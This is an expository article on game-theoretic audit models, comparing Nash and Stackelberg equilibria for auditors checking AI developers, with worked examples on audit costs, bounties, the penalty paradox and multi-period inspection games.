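# Nash and Stackelberg equilibria in audit games between AI developers and auditors

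## The two equilibrium concepts and what it means for them to coincide

An audit game is a mathematical model in which an auditor checks whether a developer keeps its obligations. In the AI case, the developer is a company that trains or runs an AI system. The auditor has too few people and too little money to check everything, the developer would gain from breaking a rule if nobody looked, and both know this. Game theorists began to study such situations in the 1960s for arms control, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also surveys applications to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. In that literature, the auditor is also called the inspector, defender or leader, and the developer is called the inspectee, attacker or follower.

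The two standard solutions to an audit game are the Stackelberg equilibrium, which applies when the auditor commits to a probability of auditing and the developer knows it, and the Nash equilibrium, which applies when neither side commits in advance. Recent work on AI audits uses both. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) uses a Nash equilibrium to study audits of machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model. The operator chooses how strong an unlearning guarantee to give and the auditor chooses how intensively to inspect, without either seeing the other's choice first. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) uses a Stackelberg model, in which the developer observes how the auditor has committed to allocate its follow-up work, then shifts its own safety effort so that the remaining harm is concentrated where the auditor sees least.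 *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim and Choo, 2026) also proposes Stackelberg models, for AI oversight with scarce reviewers. The choice of model matters less if the two equilibria coincide.

### Why the auditor randomises

In a game with one developer, one rule and one possible audit, the developer violates the rule if the auditor is sure not to audit. If the developer is sure to violate, the auditor wants to audit. If the auditor is sure to audit, the developer complies, and if the developer is sure to comply, the auditor would rather save the audit for something else. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) calls this a circular preference structure. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side always wants to change its choice.

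A mixed strategy is a random choice between actions with fixed probabilities, such as auditing with probability 0.4. A pure strategy involves no randomness. Violating becomes less attractive to the developer as the audit probability rises. The deterrence threshold is the lowest audit probability at which the developer gains nothing by violating.

### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If a player has several best responses, it is indifferent between them, and any random mix of them is also a best response.

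A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. Neither the developer, given the audit probabilities, nor the auditor, given the developer's conduct, can do better by changing strategy. The auditor therefore has no reason to switch, even if it can do so at the last moment.

With commitment, the auditor binds itself to a mixed strategy, and the developer learns the probabilities, but not the outcome of the draw, before acting. The auditor's strategy no longer has to be a best response to the developer's, since the auditor cannot revise it. These conditions are demanding, because the auditor must be unable to backtrack and the developer must see the commitment before moving. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel that triggers an inspection with a probability the developer can verify. He also argues that the auditor is the natural leader because a party with a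 legal duty to comply cannot openly declare that it will violate.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the auditor commits to a mixed strategy x, and the developer plays a mixed strategy y that is a best response to x. The auditor chooses x to maximise its own expected payoff U(x, y), knowing that the developer will respond this way. If the developer has several best responses, it plays one that is best for the auditor. This tie-breaking rule defines the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which is the standard version and the one meant by "Stackelberg equilibrium" from here on.

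The two concepts also assume the developer knows different things. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, point out that a developer who sees the audit odds needs to know only its own payoffs. If the auditor doesn't commit to the odds, the developer has to infer them, so it must also know the auditor's payoffs, which is less plausible in practice.

### A game in which the two differ

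Korzhyk and colleagues use a two-by-two game to show how much the solutions can differ. The row player, who commits in the Stackelberg version, chooses a or b, and the column player chooses c or d. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose neither player can commit. The row player gets one more from a than from b whatever the column player does, and so plays a. The column player expects this and plays c. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (a, c), where each player gets 1.

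If the row player commits to b with certainty, the column player's better reply is d, and the row player gets 2. The row player can get more by committing to a mixed strategy. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) analyzes this game with the row player committed to playing a with probability 0.49 and b with probability 0.51. The column player then expects 0.51 from d and 0.49 from c, so it plays d, and the row player gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. More generally, if the row player plays a with probability p, the column player prefers d when p is below one half, and the row player gets 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. When p is above one half, the column player switches to c, and the row player gets only p. When p is exactly one half, the column player is indifferent and plays d under the tie rule. The row player then gets 2.5, and the column player gets 0.5, half its Nash equilibrium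 payoff.

The row player gains by committing to play b some of the time, which it would never do if it were free to choose. Announcing this plan without being bound to it would not work, because the row player would go back to a and the column player would know it. Tossing a coin between a and b and showing the column player the result would not help either. The column player would reply to whichever choice came up, as Conitzer explains, and the row player could never average more than 2. The row player should instead commit to the odds. For an auditor, that means publishing the audit rate and keeping the list of audits secret.

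### Ties

The figure of 2.5 assumes that the column player breaks ties in the row player's favour, which is odd to expect of an adversary. The usual defence is that the row player hardly needs this assumption. Shifting the probabilities slightly, to 0.499 and 0.501, makes d strictly better for the column player and lowers the row player's payoff by only 0.001. Similarly, the auditor can audit slightly more often than the deterrence threshold. On this view, the tie rule is a technicality that ensures a best commitment exists.

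The defence is good but has gaps. Suppose two violations bring the developer the same payoff under every audit policy, but one harms the auditor far more. Then no change in the audit probabilities can steer the developer to the less harmful one.

The best commitment can also be fragile. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that if the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is either pure or leaves the follower an equally good reply that hurts the leader. In the game above that reply is c, and it would cut the row player's payoff from 2.5 to 0.5. Moving to probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 does not remove the danger, because the column player loses only 0.02 by mistakenly playing c, while the row player loses 2. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the row player gets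 2.4 and the column player loses 0.2 by playing c. An auditor that doubts the developer will calculate its best reply correctly has reason to accept a slightly lower payoff for a margin like that.

### Why commitment cannot hurt the auditor

By committing to the right mixed strategy, the auditor can always get at least its Nash payoff. Suppose the auditor commits to its own strategy from any Nash equilibrium. The developer's equilibrium strategy is still a best response, so under favourable tie-breaking the developer plays either that strategy or another best response that is at least as good for the auditor. This commitment therefore gives the auditor at least its Nash payoff, and the best commitment gives at least as much as this one. The commitment gain, which is the auditor's Stackelberg payoff minus its Nash payoff, is thus never negative. Committing to a pure strategy, however, can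 leave a player worse off, as when a player announces rock in rock-paper-scissors and loses.

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, went further and did without the tie rule. The leader's possible equilibrium payoffs then form an interval, and they showed that this interval is at least as good for the leader as its range of Nash payoffs: the bottom is no lower and the top is no lower. The result depends on there being two players. With three or more it no longer holds, as von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, had already reported, so it does not carry over automatically to an auditor that faces several developers who react to one another.

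### Three questions in one

To ask whether the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria coincide is to ask at least three things:

1. Policy: does the auditor audit with the same probabilities?
2. Payoff: is the auditor equally well off, so that the commitment gain is zero?
3. Conduct: does the developer violate equally often?

In the two-by-two game, commitment moves the row player from a to an even mix, raises its payoff from 1 to 2.5, and moves the column player from c to d. In von Stengel's basic inspection game, commitment changes only some of these things. The auditor audits with the same probability either way, but the developer complies instead of sometimes violating, and the auditor is better off. Comparing only the audit probabilities would therefore miss the effect of commitment.

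When a game has several equilibria, a sensible reading of the policy question is whether every Stackelberg strategy of the auditor is also its strategy in some Nash equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a class of airport-security games. If the auditor is restricted to pure strategies, the Stackelberg outcome is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the auditor's choice is a best response to the developer's reply, because the developer is already playing a best response. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) states this test formally. The pure commitment to b fails it, because against d the row player would rather play a.

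*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that when the auditor can commit to a mixed strategy but its best commitment is a pure one, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium if the developer's best response is unique. A small enough shift in the auditor's probabilities would leave that response unchanged, so if any such shift raised the auditor's payoff, the auditor would have committed to it instead. In games where the developer never has tied best responses to a pure strategy, the auditor can therefore do better than in every Nash equilibrium only by randomising.

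Interchangeability is a separate property that concerns only the Nash equilibria. Equilibria are interchangeable if, whenever (x, y) and (x′, y′) are equilibria, (x, y′) and (x′, y) are too. This fails when two drivers meet on a narrow road. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, but if one keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash. When equilibria are interchangeable, an auditor can play its strategy from any of them without guessing which one the developer has in mind. Commitment can still help in such games. The two-by-two game has only one Nash equilibrium, so interchangeability holds trivially, yet commitment raises the row player's payoff from 1 to 2.5.

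### The zero-sum benchmark

In a two-person zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose the auditor in such a game commits to x. The developer's best response maximises its own payoff, which here is the same as minimising the auditor's. So the auditor does best with the x whose worst case is least bad, and its Stackelberg payoff is

max over x of min over y of U(x, y).

In a Nash equilibrium the auditor gets at least its Stackelberg payoff, the max over x of the min over y of U(x, y), since it could always switch to the x that guarantees this amount. It gets at most the min over y of the max over x of U(x, y), since the developer could switch to a strategy that holds the auditor to that amount. By John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, these two numbers are equal in finite zero-sum games, so the Nash payoff equals the Stackelberg payoff.

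The auditor's optimal strategies are also the same under both concepts. They are its minimax strategies, which minimize the developer's best attainable payoff. How the developer breaks ties no longer matters, since replies that are equally good for the developer are equally bad for the auditor.

Players can still behave differently when the two equilibria give the same payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, the expected payoff is zero in both. A player who knows that the opponent has committed to playing each move with probability one third can play rock every time without lowering their expected payoff. In the Nash equilibrium, the same player has to mix, because the opponent could respond to a fixed choice.

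Audits are not zero-sum, because both the developer and the auditor prefer compliance to a caught violation. Von Stengel, following work by Michael Maschler in the 1960s, sets both sides' payoffs from compliance at zero. A missed violation gives the developer 1 and the auditor −1. A caught violation gives the developer a negative payoff, the penalty, and gives the auditor a payoff between −1 and 0. The auditor would rather catch a violation than miss it, but still prefers compliance, since a violation means that inspections failed to deter.

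This shared preference creates the gap between the two equilibria. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, the payoffs also stay equal in some games that are not zero-sum, if a player who improves its own payoff by changing strategy never improves the other's. Audit games don't meet this condition, because a developer who is certain to be audited helps both itself and the auditor by switching from violation to compliance.

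The same paper contains a result that closely fits audits. In a game without accidental ties, a Nash equilibrium in which both players choose every option with some probability gives the leader a strictly lower payoff than the best commitment does, unless the leader's Nash strategy also maximizes the leader's worst-case payoff. In such an equilibrium, the developer is indifferent between complying and violating, and the auditor's payoff is an average over the two. If the auditor instead commits to auditing slightly more often than in equilibrium, the developer always complies, and the auditor gets the payoff from compliance instead of the average.

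## A single costly audit

The simplest audit game has one developer, one rule and one audit, which the auditor can carry out or skip. Suppose carrying out the audit reduces the auditor's payoff by 1, whatever the result. The auditor loses 10 from a violation it misses and 3 from one it catches, so its total loss when it catches a violation is 4, including the audit. The developer gains 2 from an undetected violation, loses 3 from one the auditor catches, and gets 0 from complying. The numbers are invented, and this game is the running example from here on. Each cell gives the auditor's payoff first.

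| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit** | −1, 0 | −4, −3 |
| **No audit** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

The table assumes that an audit always reveals a violation, which is more than real audits of AI systems can promise.

### Solving the game both ways

If the auditor audits with probability p, violating gives the developer an expected payoff of −3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 5p, and complying gives 0. The two are equal at p = 0.4, the deterrence threshold. The developer violates if p is below this threshold and complies if p is above it.

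Suppose first that neither side can commit. No pair of pure strategies is stable, so both sides have to randomise, and a player randomises only when it is indifferent between its options. The auditor must therefore audit with probability 0.4, the only rate that leaves the developer indifferent. If the developer violates with probability q, auditing gives the auditor −1 − 3q, because it always loses 1 from the audit itself and another 3 if there is a violation. Not auditing gives it −10q. These are equal when 7q = 1, so the developer violates with probability 1/7, and the auditor's expected payoff is −10/7, or about −1.43.

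Rasmusen (2005), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, a chapter of a game theory textbook, suggests two ways to interpret a violation rate such as 1/7 without assuming that a developer chooses at random whether to break the rules. There may be many otherwise identical developers, of whom one in seven always violates while the rest always comply. Or there may be a single developer from such a population, and the auditor doesn't know which kind it faces. Rasmusen also concedes a weakness of mixed equilibria. The developer is indifferent between violating and complying, so it has no positive reason to violate exactly one time in seven. Yet if it violated slightly less often, the auditor would stop auditing and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

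The auditor commits to auditing with probability 0.4. The developer is then indifferent between complying and violating, and under the tie rule it complies. The auditor pays for an audit 40 percent of the time and suffers no violations, so its payoff is −0.4. The commitment gain is 10/7 − 0.4 = 36/35, or about 1.03.

| | Nash | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Audit probability | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Violation probability | 1/7 | 0 |
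| Auditor's payoff | −1.43 | −0.4 |
| Developer's payoff | 0 | 0 |

The developer is no worse off for facing a bound auditor.

### Proposition 1

Von Stengel proved (Proposition 1) that this pattern holds in any two-by-two game with the circular preferences of an audit. In these games, the deterrence threshold p* is the developer's gain from violating without an audit, divided by the sum of that gain and the developer's loss from violating under an audit. In the running example, p* = 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4.

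The proposition needs one more condition, which is that at the threshold the auditor would rather the developer complied. Write A and C for the auditor's payoffs from compliance with and without an audit, and B and D for its payoffs from violation with and without an audit. The condition is

p\*A + (1 − p\*)C > p\*B + (1 − p\*)D.

In the running example, the left side is −0.4 and the right side is −7.6, so the condition holds. The game then has a single Nash equilibrium, in which the auditor audits with probability p\* and the developer mixes. The auditor's best commitment is also p\*, but the developer responds to it by complying for certain. The auditor is strictly better off with this commitment than in the Nash equilibrium, and the developer's payoff is the same.

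The proof covers every audit rate the auditor could commit to. Below p\*, the developer violates. The auditor would rather catch a violation than miss it, so its payoff rises with the audit rate, in the example from −10 with no audits towards −7.6 as the rate nears 0.4. Above p\*, the developer complies and further audits are wasted, so the payoff falls as the rate rises, from almost −0.4 just above the threshold to −1 when the auditor always audits. The best rate is therefore p\*, provided the developer complies at that rate.

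If the developer violated at p\*, where it is indifferent, the auditor would want to audit slightly more often than p\*. But no increase would be optimal, because an increase half as large would always do better. The commitment game therefore has an equilibrium only if the developer complies at p\*. Maschler assumed that it would comply.

The Nash payoff is lower because the developer sometimes violates at the same audit rate: 6/7 × (−0.4) + 1/7 × (−7.6) = −10/7.

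The audit rate is 0.4 under both concepts because it depends only on the developer's payoffs. In the Nash equilibrium, this is the rate at which the developer is willing to mix, and under commitment it is the lowest rate that deters the developer.

### Why the auditor has to be bound

The commitment outcome is not a Nash equilibrium. If the developer is certain to comply, the auditor gets −0.4 by auditing at the promised rate and 0 by not auditing. An auditor that could still change its mind would therefore stop auditing, and a developer that foresaw this would violate. Von Stengel draws the same conclusion, and Rasmusen, whose auditor is a tax authority, stresses that the authority must carry out its costly audits even though the taxpayers obey.

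Without commitment, an audit is worth its cost only because the developer might violate. Auditing a violator saves the auditor 7 before the cost of the audit, so at a violation rate of 1/7 the expected saving equals the audit's cost of 1. With commitment there is no such saving, so the auditor is no longer indifferent and would rather skip each audit that the draw calls for. For this reason Rasmusen prefers to call an announced audit rate a pure strategy, an irreversible choice of a number between 0 and 1, and he reserves the term "mixed strategy" for a player who is indifferent between actions.

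The successful auditor also looks useless, because it carries out about forty audits in a hundred rounds and finds nothing. Anyone who judged it by its findings might well cut its budget, and the developer would then start committing violations.

### The cost of an audit

The value of commitment depends on the cost of auditing a compliant developer. In the running example, suppose an audit costs k instead of 1, so that the auditor gets −k from auditing a compliant developer and −3 − k from catching a violation. In the Nash equilibrium, the developer violates with probability k/7, as long as k is at most 7, and the auditor gets −10k/7. With commitment, the auditor gets −0.4k. The gain from commitment is therefore 36k/35, which is proportional to the cost of an audit.

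When audits are free, the auditor gains nothing by committing to an audit rate. The developer complies in every Nash equilibrium, and the auditor audits with any probability from 0.4 upwards. The same probabilities are the auditor's best commitments, so the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria have the same audit rates, payoffs and developer behavior. The game is still far from zero-sum, because both sides prefer compliance to a caught violation. That shared preference is therefore not enough to make the two equilibria differ. Auditing a compliant developer must also leave the auditor worse off, either by costing money or by using up an audit that it could have used elsewhere.

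Expensive audits bring out a further effect.

| Cost of an audit | Violation rate, Nash | Auditor's payoff, Nash | Auditor's payoff, commitment | Commitment gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/7 | −1.43 | −0.4 | 1.03 |
| 3.5 | 1/2 | −5 | −1.4 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 1 | −10 | −2.8 | 7.2 |
| 15 | 1 | −10 | −6 | 4 |
| 25 | 1 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

Once an audit costs more than 7, catching a violation costs the auditor more than missing it. An auditor that hasn't committed to an audit rate therefore never audits, and the developer always violates. An auditor that commits to auditing 40% of the time still gets full compliance. It pays 40% of an audit's cost on average and avoids the whole loss of 10 from a missed violation, so committing is worthwhile until an audit costs 25.

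Rasmusen shows with a tax example that the auditor must also be able to commit to a random rate to gain from moving first. Preventing or catching a tax cheat is worth 4 to the authority, and an audit costs it C < 4. Obeying costs the taxpayer 1, and the fine for cheating is F > 1. If both sides move at once, the taxpayer cheats with probability C/4, the authority audits with probability 1/F, and the authority gets 4 − C. If the authority moves first but can only audit everybody or nobody, it audits everybody, all taxpayers obey, and it again gets 4 − C. If it can announce a random rate, it chooses 1/F, all taxpayers obey, and it gets 4 − C/F. With C = 2 and F = 4, the authority's three payoffs are 2, 2 and 3.5.

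Committing to audit every time gains Rasmusen's authority nothing, because it gets as much from catching a cheat as from preventing one. In the running example, the same commitment raises the auditor's payoff slightly, from −1.43 to −1. That auditor still loses 3 when it catches a violation, so it has more to gain from deterrence, even if it must audit constantly.

### An auditor paid by findings

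Proposition 1 requires the auditor to prefer compliance at the threshold, but an auditor with a stake in finding violations may not. As another worked example, suppose the auditor receives a bounty that raises its payoff for catching a violation from −4 to +20, while everything else stays the same.

The developer's payoffs haven't changed, so the deterrence threshold is still 0.4. If the developer complies at that audit rate, the auditor gets −0.4 as before. If the developer violates, the auditor gets 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2. The auditor now does best by committing to a rate just under 0.4, where the developer always violates and the auditor gets almost 2. At exactly 0.4 the developer is indifferent and, under the tie rule, chooses what suits the auditor, which is now to violate. The auditor prefers a violation at this rate only if catching one is worth more than 14 to it, since 0.4 × 14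 − 0.6 × 10 = −0.4. Below that value the bounty has no effect on an auditor that commits to a rate, because the auditor deters the developer and never earns the bounty.

Without commitment, the same bounty reduces violations, as its designers would hope. Auditing gives the auditor −1 + 21q and not auditing gives it −10q, and the two are equal at q = 1/31. The violation rate therefore falls from about 14 percent to about 3 percent, because the bounty makes an audit worthwhile even when a violation is unlikely. With commitment, the bounty raises the violation rate from zero to 100 percent, because the auditor commits to an audit rate low enough that the developer chooses to violate, and then collects the bounty when it catches a violation.

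The audit rate is 0.4 or slightly less in every case, so it reveals none of this. Measured by the original payoffs, which leave out the bounty, the outcome is worth about −7.6 with commitment and −0.63 without it. Commitment cannot hurt the auditor, but it can badly hurt the people the auditor is supposed to work for. One remedy is for a regulator with the original payoffs to fix the rate a little above 0.4. The developer then complies, and even with the bounty, the auditor has no way to bring the violations back.

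### The penalty paradox

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that raising the fine does not reduce violations at a Nash equilibrium. His game is between drivers, who may speed, and police, who may enforce the limit, and it has the same circular preferences as an audit. In the mixed equilibrium, each side's rate must leave the other side indifferent, so the violation rate depends only on the police's payoffs and the enforcement rate depends only on the drivers'. A higher fine changes only the drivers' payoffs, so it lowers the enforcement rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged.

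In the running example, let the developer's loss from a caught violation rise from 3 to 8. The deterrence threshold and the Nash audit rate both fall to 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2. The auditor's payoffs for each outcome are unchanged, so the developer still violates one time in seven. The chance of an undetected violation rises from 8.6 to 11.4 percent. The auditor's expected payoff stays at −10/7 because the auditor loses as much from additional missed violations as it saves on audits.

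Rewarding good conduct doesn't lower the violation rate either. Paying the developer 1 whenever it complies also lowers the audit rate to 0.2 and leaves the violation rate at 1/7. Tsebelis's *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990) accordingly offered the model as an alternative to theories that would reduce crime through better social conditions and to those that rely on harsher penalties. In his account, either measure may work for a while. For example, drivers slow down, the police notice and ease off, and the drivers speed up again. Lowering the violation rate permanently requires changing the auditor's payoffs, for instance by making audits cheaper. Halving the cost of an audit in the running example halves the Nash violation rate.

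Tsebelis calls the ordinary view of penalties the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, because the weather doesn't respond to the decision. A driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of meeting the police the same way, because the police respond to how drivers behave. A driver who does so is like Crusoe assuming he is alone on the island. Tsebelis finds the same mistake in writing on regulation, economic sanctions and the control of subordinates.

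### What the fine does under commitment

Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the auditor is bound to an audit rate. If the rate is fixed and known, the developer's conduct doesn't change its chance of being audited. Suppose a rule or a budget fixes the rate at 0.3. With the loss at 3, the developer's expected payoff from violating is 2 − 5 × 0.3 = 0.5, so it always violates. With the loss at 8, the expected payoff is 2 − 10 × 0.3 = −1, so it always complies.

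An auditor that can commit to any audit rate already deters the developer, and a higher fine lets it do so with fewer audits. Raising the developer's loss from 3 to 8 lets the auditor cut its audit rate from 0.4 to 0.2, which improves its payoff from −0.4 to −0.2. The violation rate stays at zero. The gain from commitment grows from 1.03 to 1.23, because the auditor benefits from the higher fine only if it is committed to its audit rate.

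Tsebelis claimed that both of his equilibrium formulas still apply when the police choose an enforcement rate and the public responds to it, which he identified as a Stackelberg equilibrium. Proposition 1 confirms his formula for the enforcement rate, but it gives a violation rate of zero, contrary to his other formula. He argued that police who had chosen too high a rate would want to lower it once the public stopped violating. This is true of police who can revise their choice, but police who have committed to a rate cannot.

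He also applied the formulas to games in which the potential violator moves first, such as a country that decides whether to risk sanctions. The formulas don't apply to the running example if the developer moves first and the auditor can see what it did. The auditor would then audit only if it saw a violation, so the developer would comply and no audit would take place. The paradox arises only if a violation stays hidden until someone checks and the auditor is free to change its plans.

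### Objections to the paradox

In *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) object that the proposition fails when the policy-maker moves first. They add that even in simultaneous play it holds only if the changes in payoffs are small enough and the available policies are discrete.

The size of the change matters because the game must keep its circular preferences. If the fine is so low that the developer still comes out 1 ahead after being caught, the developer always violates. If the fine is high enough that the developer comes out 1 behind, the Nash violation rate falls to 1/7. Raising the fine beyond that does not lower the rate further. Tsebelis accepts in his discussion of sanctions that a penalty smaller than the benefit of the offence leads to constant offending.

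The point about discrete policies matters more in practice. In a two-by-two game the auditor either audits or doesn't, and each extra bit of audit probability costs the same as the last. Rasmusen warns that such a model can mislead if costs really rise faster than effort, as when police officers have to spend more and more hours a day on the street. Suppose the auditor in the running example chooses an intensity p between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of catching a violation, and that it costs p² instead of p. The auditor raises the intensity until the cost of a little more, 2p per unit, equals the expected saving, 7q. The developer is still indifferent at p = 0.4, so the violation rate is 0.8/7, or about 11 percent. If the developer's loss rises from 3 to 8, the intensity falls to 0.2 and the violation rate to 0.4/7, or about 6 percent. The higher fine now reduces violations even without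 commitment, because a little more auditing costs less at the lower intensity, so a lower violation rate is enough to justify it.

Another objection concerns who receives the fine. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, a 2016 working paper, argues that the paradox is misleading in tax evasion because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. For example, if the auditor in the running game kept the fine of 3, a caught violation would be worth −4 + 3 = −1 to it, and the Nash violation rate would be 1/10. Raising the fine to 8 would make a caught violation worth 4 and lower the rate to 1/15. This auditor gains from the fines, but not enough to invite violations if it could commit. At a fine of 8, the threshold is 0.2, and the auditor would prefer violations to compliance only if a caught violation were worth more than 39.

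*Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilt the game using findings from studies mainly from the United Kingdom and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending, though less reliably than incentives for people who obey the law do. Both conclusions contradict Tsebelis's model, in which neither measure has any lasting effect.

Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, defended the result with two further models, one in which each side is unsure of the other's payoffs and one in which both have more than two strategies. In both models, penalties again changed how the police behaved but not the amount of crime. However, the 1989 paper had already allowed that, when several offences are possible, a new penalty may change which of them the offender mixes between. A heavier fine could then change conduct by driving out one offence entirely.

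The field evidence that Tsebelis cited in 1989 was indirect. He relied on Daniel Nagin's 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found the evidence too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. This does not show that penalties have no effect. Heavier penalties may also be a response to rising crime, which would hide any deterrence in the data. Laboratory experiments test the paradox more fairly because researchers can change the fine while keeping everything else fixed.

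## A fixed number of audits over many periods

In the oldest audit games, the auditor has a fixed number of audits to use over many occasions, so even if audits are free to carry out, auditing a compliant developer leaves one fewer for later. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for the RAND Corporation, studies this problem. Its inspector can examine only a fixed number of items from an assembly line, under a treaty limiting military production, or of seismic events, under a nuclear test ban. The sampling plan has to allow for an opponent who may tamper with the population being sampled.

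*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes Dresher's model as the earliest known inspection game over time. The inspector gets 1 for detecting a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none. The game is zero-sum, so the inspector gains nothing by announcing its inspection probabilities in advance. The payoffs are strange for a treaty, because the inspector would rather catch a violation than have the treaty kept.

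*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) drops the zero-sum assumption and lets the inspector choose to announce its mixed strategy in advance. The other player has promised to perform a duty, so it cannot openly threaten to break that promise. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) calls this kind of announcement the "inspector-leadership principle" and says that various international safeguards systems use it.

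### The recursive game

Von Stengel extended these models to a developer that may violate more than once. There are n periods, m audits and k intended violations, with at most one violation per period. In each period, the auditor decides whether to audit and the developer decides whether to violate, without seeing each other's choice for that period. The developer sees each audit, so it knows how many are left. The auditor learns of a violation only if it audits in the same period. Such an audit always catches the developer, and the game then ends. Von Stengel justifies ending the game there because an identified violator may face much tighter surveillance.

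Both sides get 0 from compliance. For each i from 1 to k, the developer gains rᵢ from its i-th undetected violation and the auditor loses rᵢ. If the auditor catches a violation that would have been worth r, the developer loses b times r and the auditor loses a times r, where b is at least 0 and a lies between 0 and 1. The developer keeps its earlier gains. Once as many audits as periods remain, the auditor audits in every period and the developer complies. Once no audits remain, the developer violates in every period until it has carried out its k violations.

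The game is recursive because each period is a two-by-two game whose payoffs include the values of the shorter games that may follow. It can therefore be solved from the last period backwards. Von Stengel found explicit formulas for the result, built from two sums:

s(n, m) = bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + C(n, 2)bᵐ⁻² + … + C(n, m)

t(n, m, k) = r₁C(n − 1, m) + r₂C(n − 2, m) + … + rₖC(n − k, m)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and it is zero if i is larger than n. A third sum, ŝ(n, m), is the same as s(n, m) with −a in place of b.

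| | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an audit now | s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m) | the same |
| Auditor's payoff | −t(n, m, k) / ŝ(n, m) | −t(n, m, k) / s(n, m) |
| Developer's payoff | t(n, m, k) / s(n, m) | the same |

These formulas apply when at least one audit remains but there are fewer audits than periods left. Without commitment, the developer mixes between violating and complying. With commitment, it complies until the audits run out, so the auditor never catches a violation and every loss it suffers is an equal gain to the developer. The two payoffs in the right-hand column therefore add to zero, although the game is not zero-sum.

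### Two months and one audit

The smallest interesting case has two months, one audit and one intended violation worth 1. Let b = 1 and a = 0.5, so that getting caught costs the developer as much as it hoped to gain, and a caught violation costs the auditor half as much as a missed one. The choices in month 1 lead to these payoffs, the auditor's first:

| | Developer complies in month 1 | Developer violates in month 1 |
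|---|---|---|
| **Audit in month 1** | −1, 1 | −0.5, −1 |
| **No audit in month 1** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

In the top left cell, the auditor wastes its audit on a developer that complied. It has no audit left for month 2, so the developer violates then without risk. In the bottom left cell, the auditor still has its audit and uses it in month 2, and the developer complies in both months.

Suppose the auditor audits in month 1 with probability p and the developer violates in month 1 with probability q. The developer gets p from complying and 1 − 2p from violating, which are equal at p = 1/3. The auditor gets −1 + 0.5q from auditing and −q from waiting, which are equal at q = 2/3. These probabilities form the Nash equilibrium, in which the auditor gets −2/3. Avenhaus and Krieger solve the two-period game with general payoffs, and their formulas give the same numbers.

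With commitment, the audit probability in month 1 is again 1/3, but the developer now complies in that month, as in the single-audit game. The auditor gets −1/3 instead of −2/3, and the developer gets 1/3 with or without commitment. Unlike in the single-audit game, the developer still violates in month 2 if the audit has already been used, which happens with probability 1/3. Commitment lowers the chance of at least one violation from 7/9 to 1/3.

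Von Stengel proves (Theorem 4) that all Nash equilibria of this game give the same payoffs, which makes this comparison clearer. Games over several periods often have several Nash payoffs when players can make threats about later moves. Suppose the developer threatens to violate in month 2 even if the auditor has saved its audit and is certain to catch it. If the developer complies in month 1, saving the audit is then worth −0.5 to the auditor instead of 0. Using it in month 1 is still worth −1, so the threat changes nothing. Apart from such threats, each side's equilibrium payoff is already the lowest that the other can force on it. The proof requires a known last period, and relationships without a fixed end can have many equilibria.

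### What the developer would gain by leading

The result depends heavily on Maschler's assumption that only the inspector can announce its odds. Suppose the developer in the two-month game could instead commit to violating in month 1 with a probability just under 2/3. The auditor would then do slightly better by saving its audit for month 2, so the developer would face no audit in month 1 and would get almost 2/3, nearly twice its Nash equilibrium payoff. The auditor would get about the same as in the Nash equilibrium.

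So both sides would like to lead, and only the developer's promise to comply stops it from doing so. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis likewise find it reasonable, for arms control, to assume that only one side can lead. That assumption would be harder to defend if the developer had made no such promise.

### Twelve months and three audits

Suppose the auditor has three audits for a calendar year, with one intended violation and the same a and b. Then s(12, 3) = 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 and s(11, 2) = 1 + 11 + 55 = 67, so the auditor audits in January with probability 67/299, or about 0.22. The other two sums are t(12, 3, 1) = C(11, 3) = 165 and ŝ(12, 3) = 189.875. The auditor's payoff is −165/189.875, about −0.87, without commitment and −165/299, about −0.55, with it.

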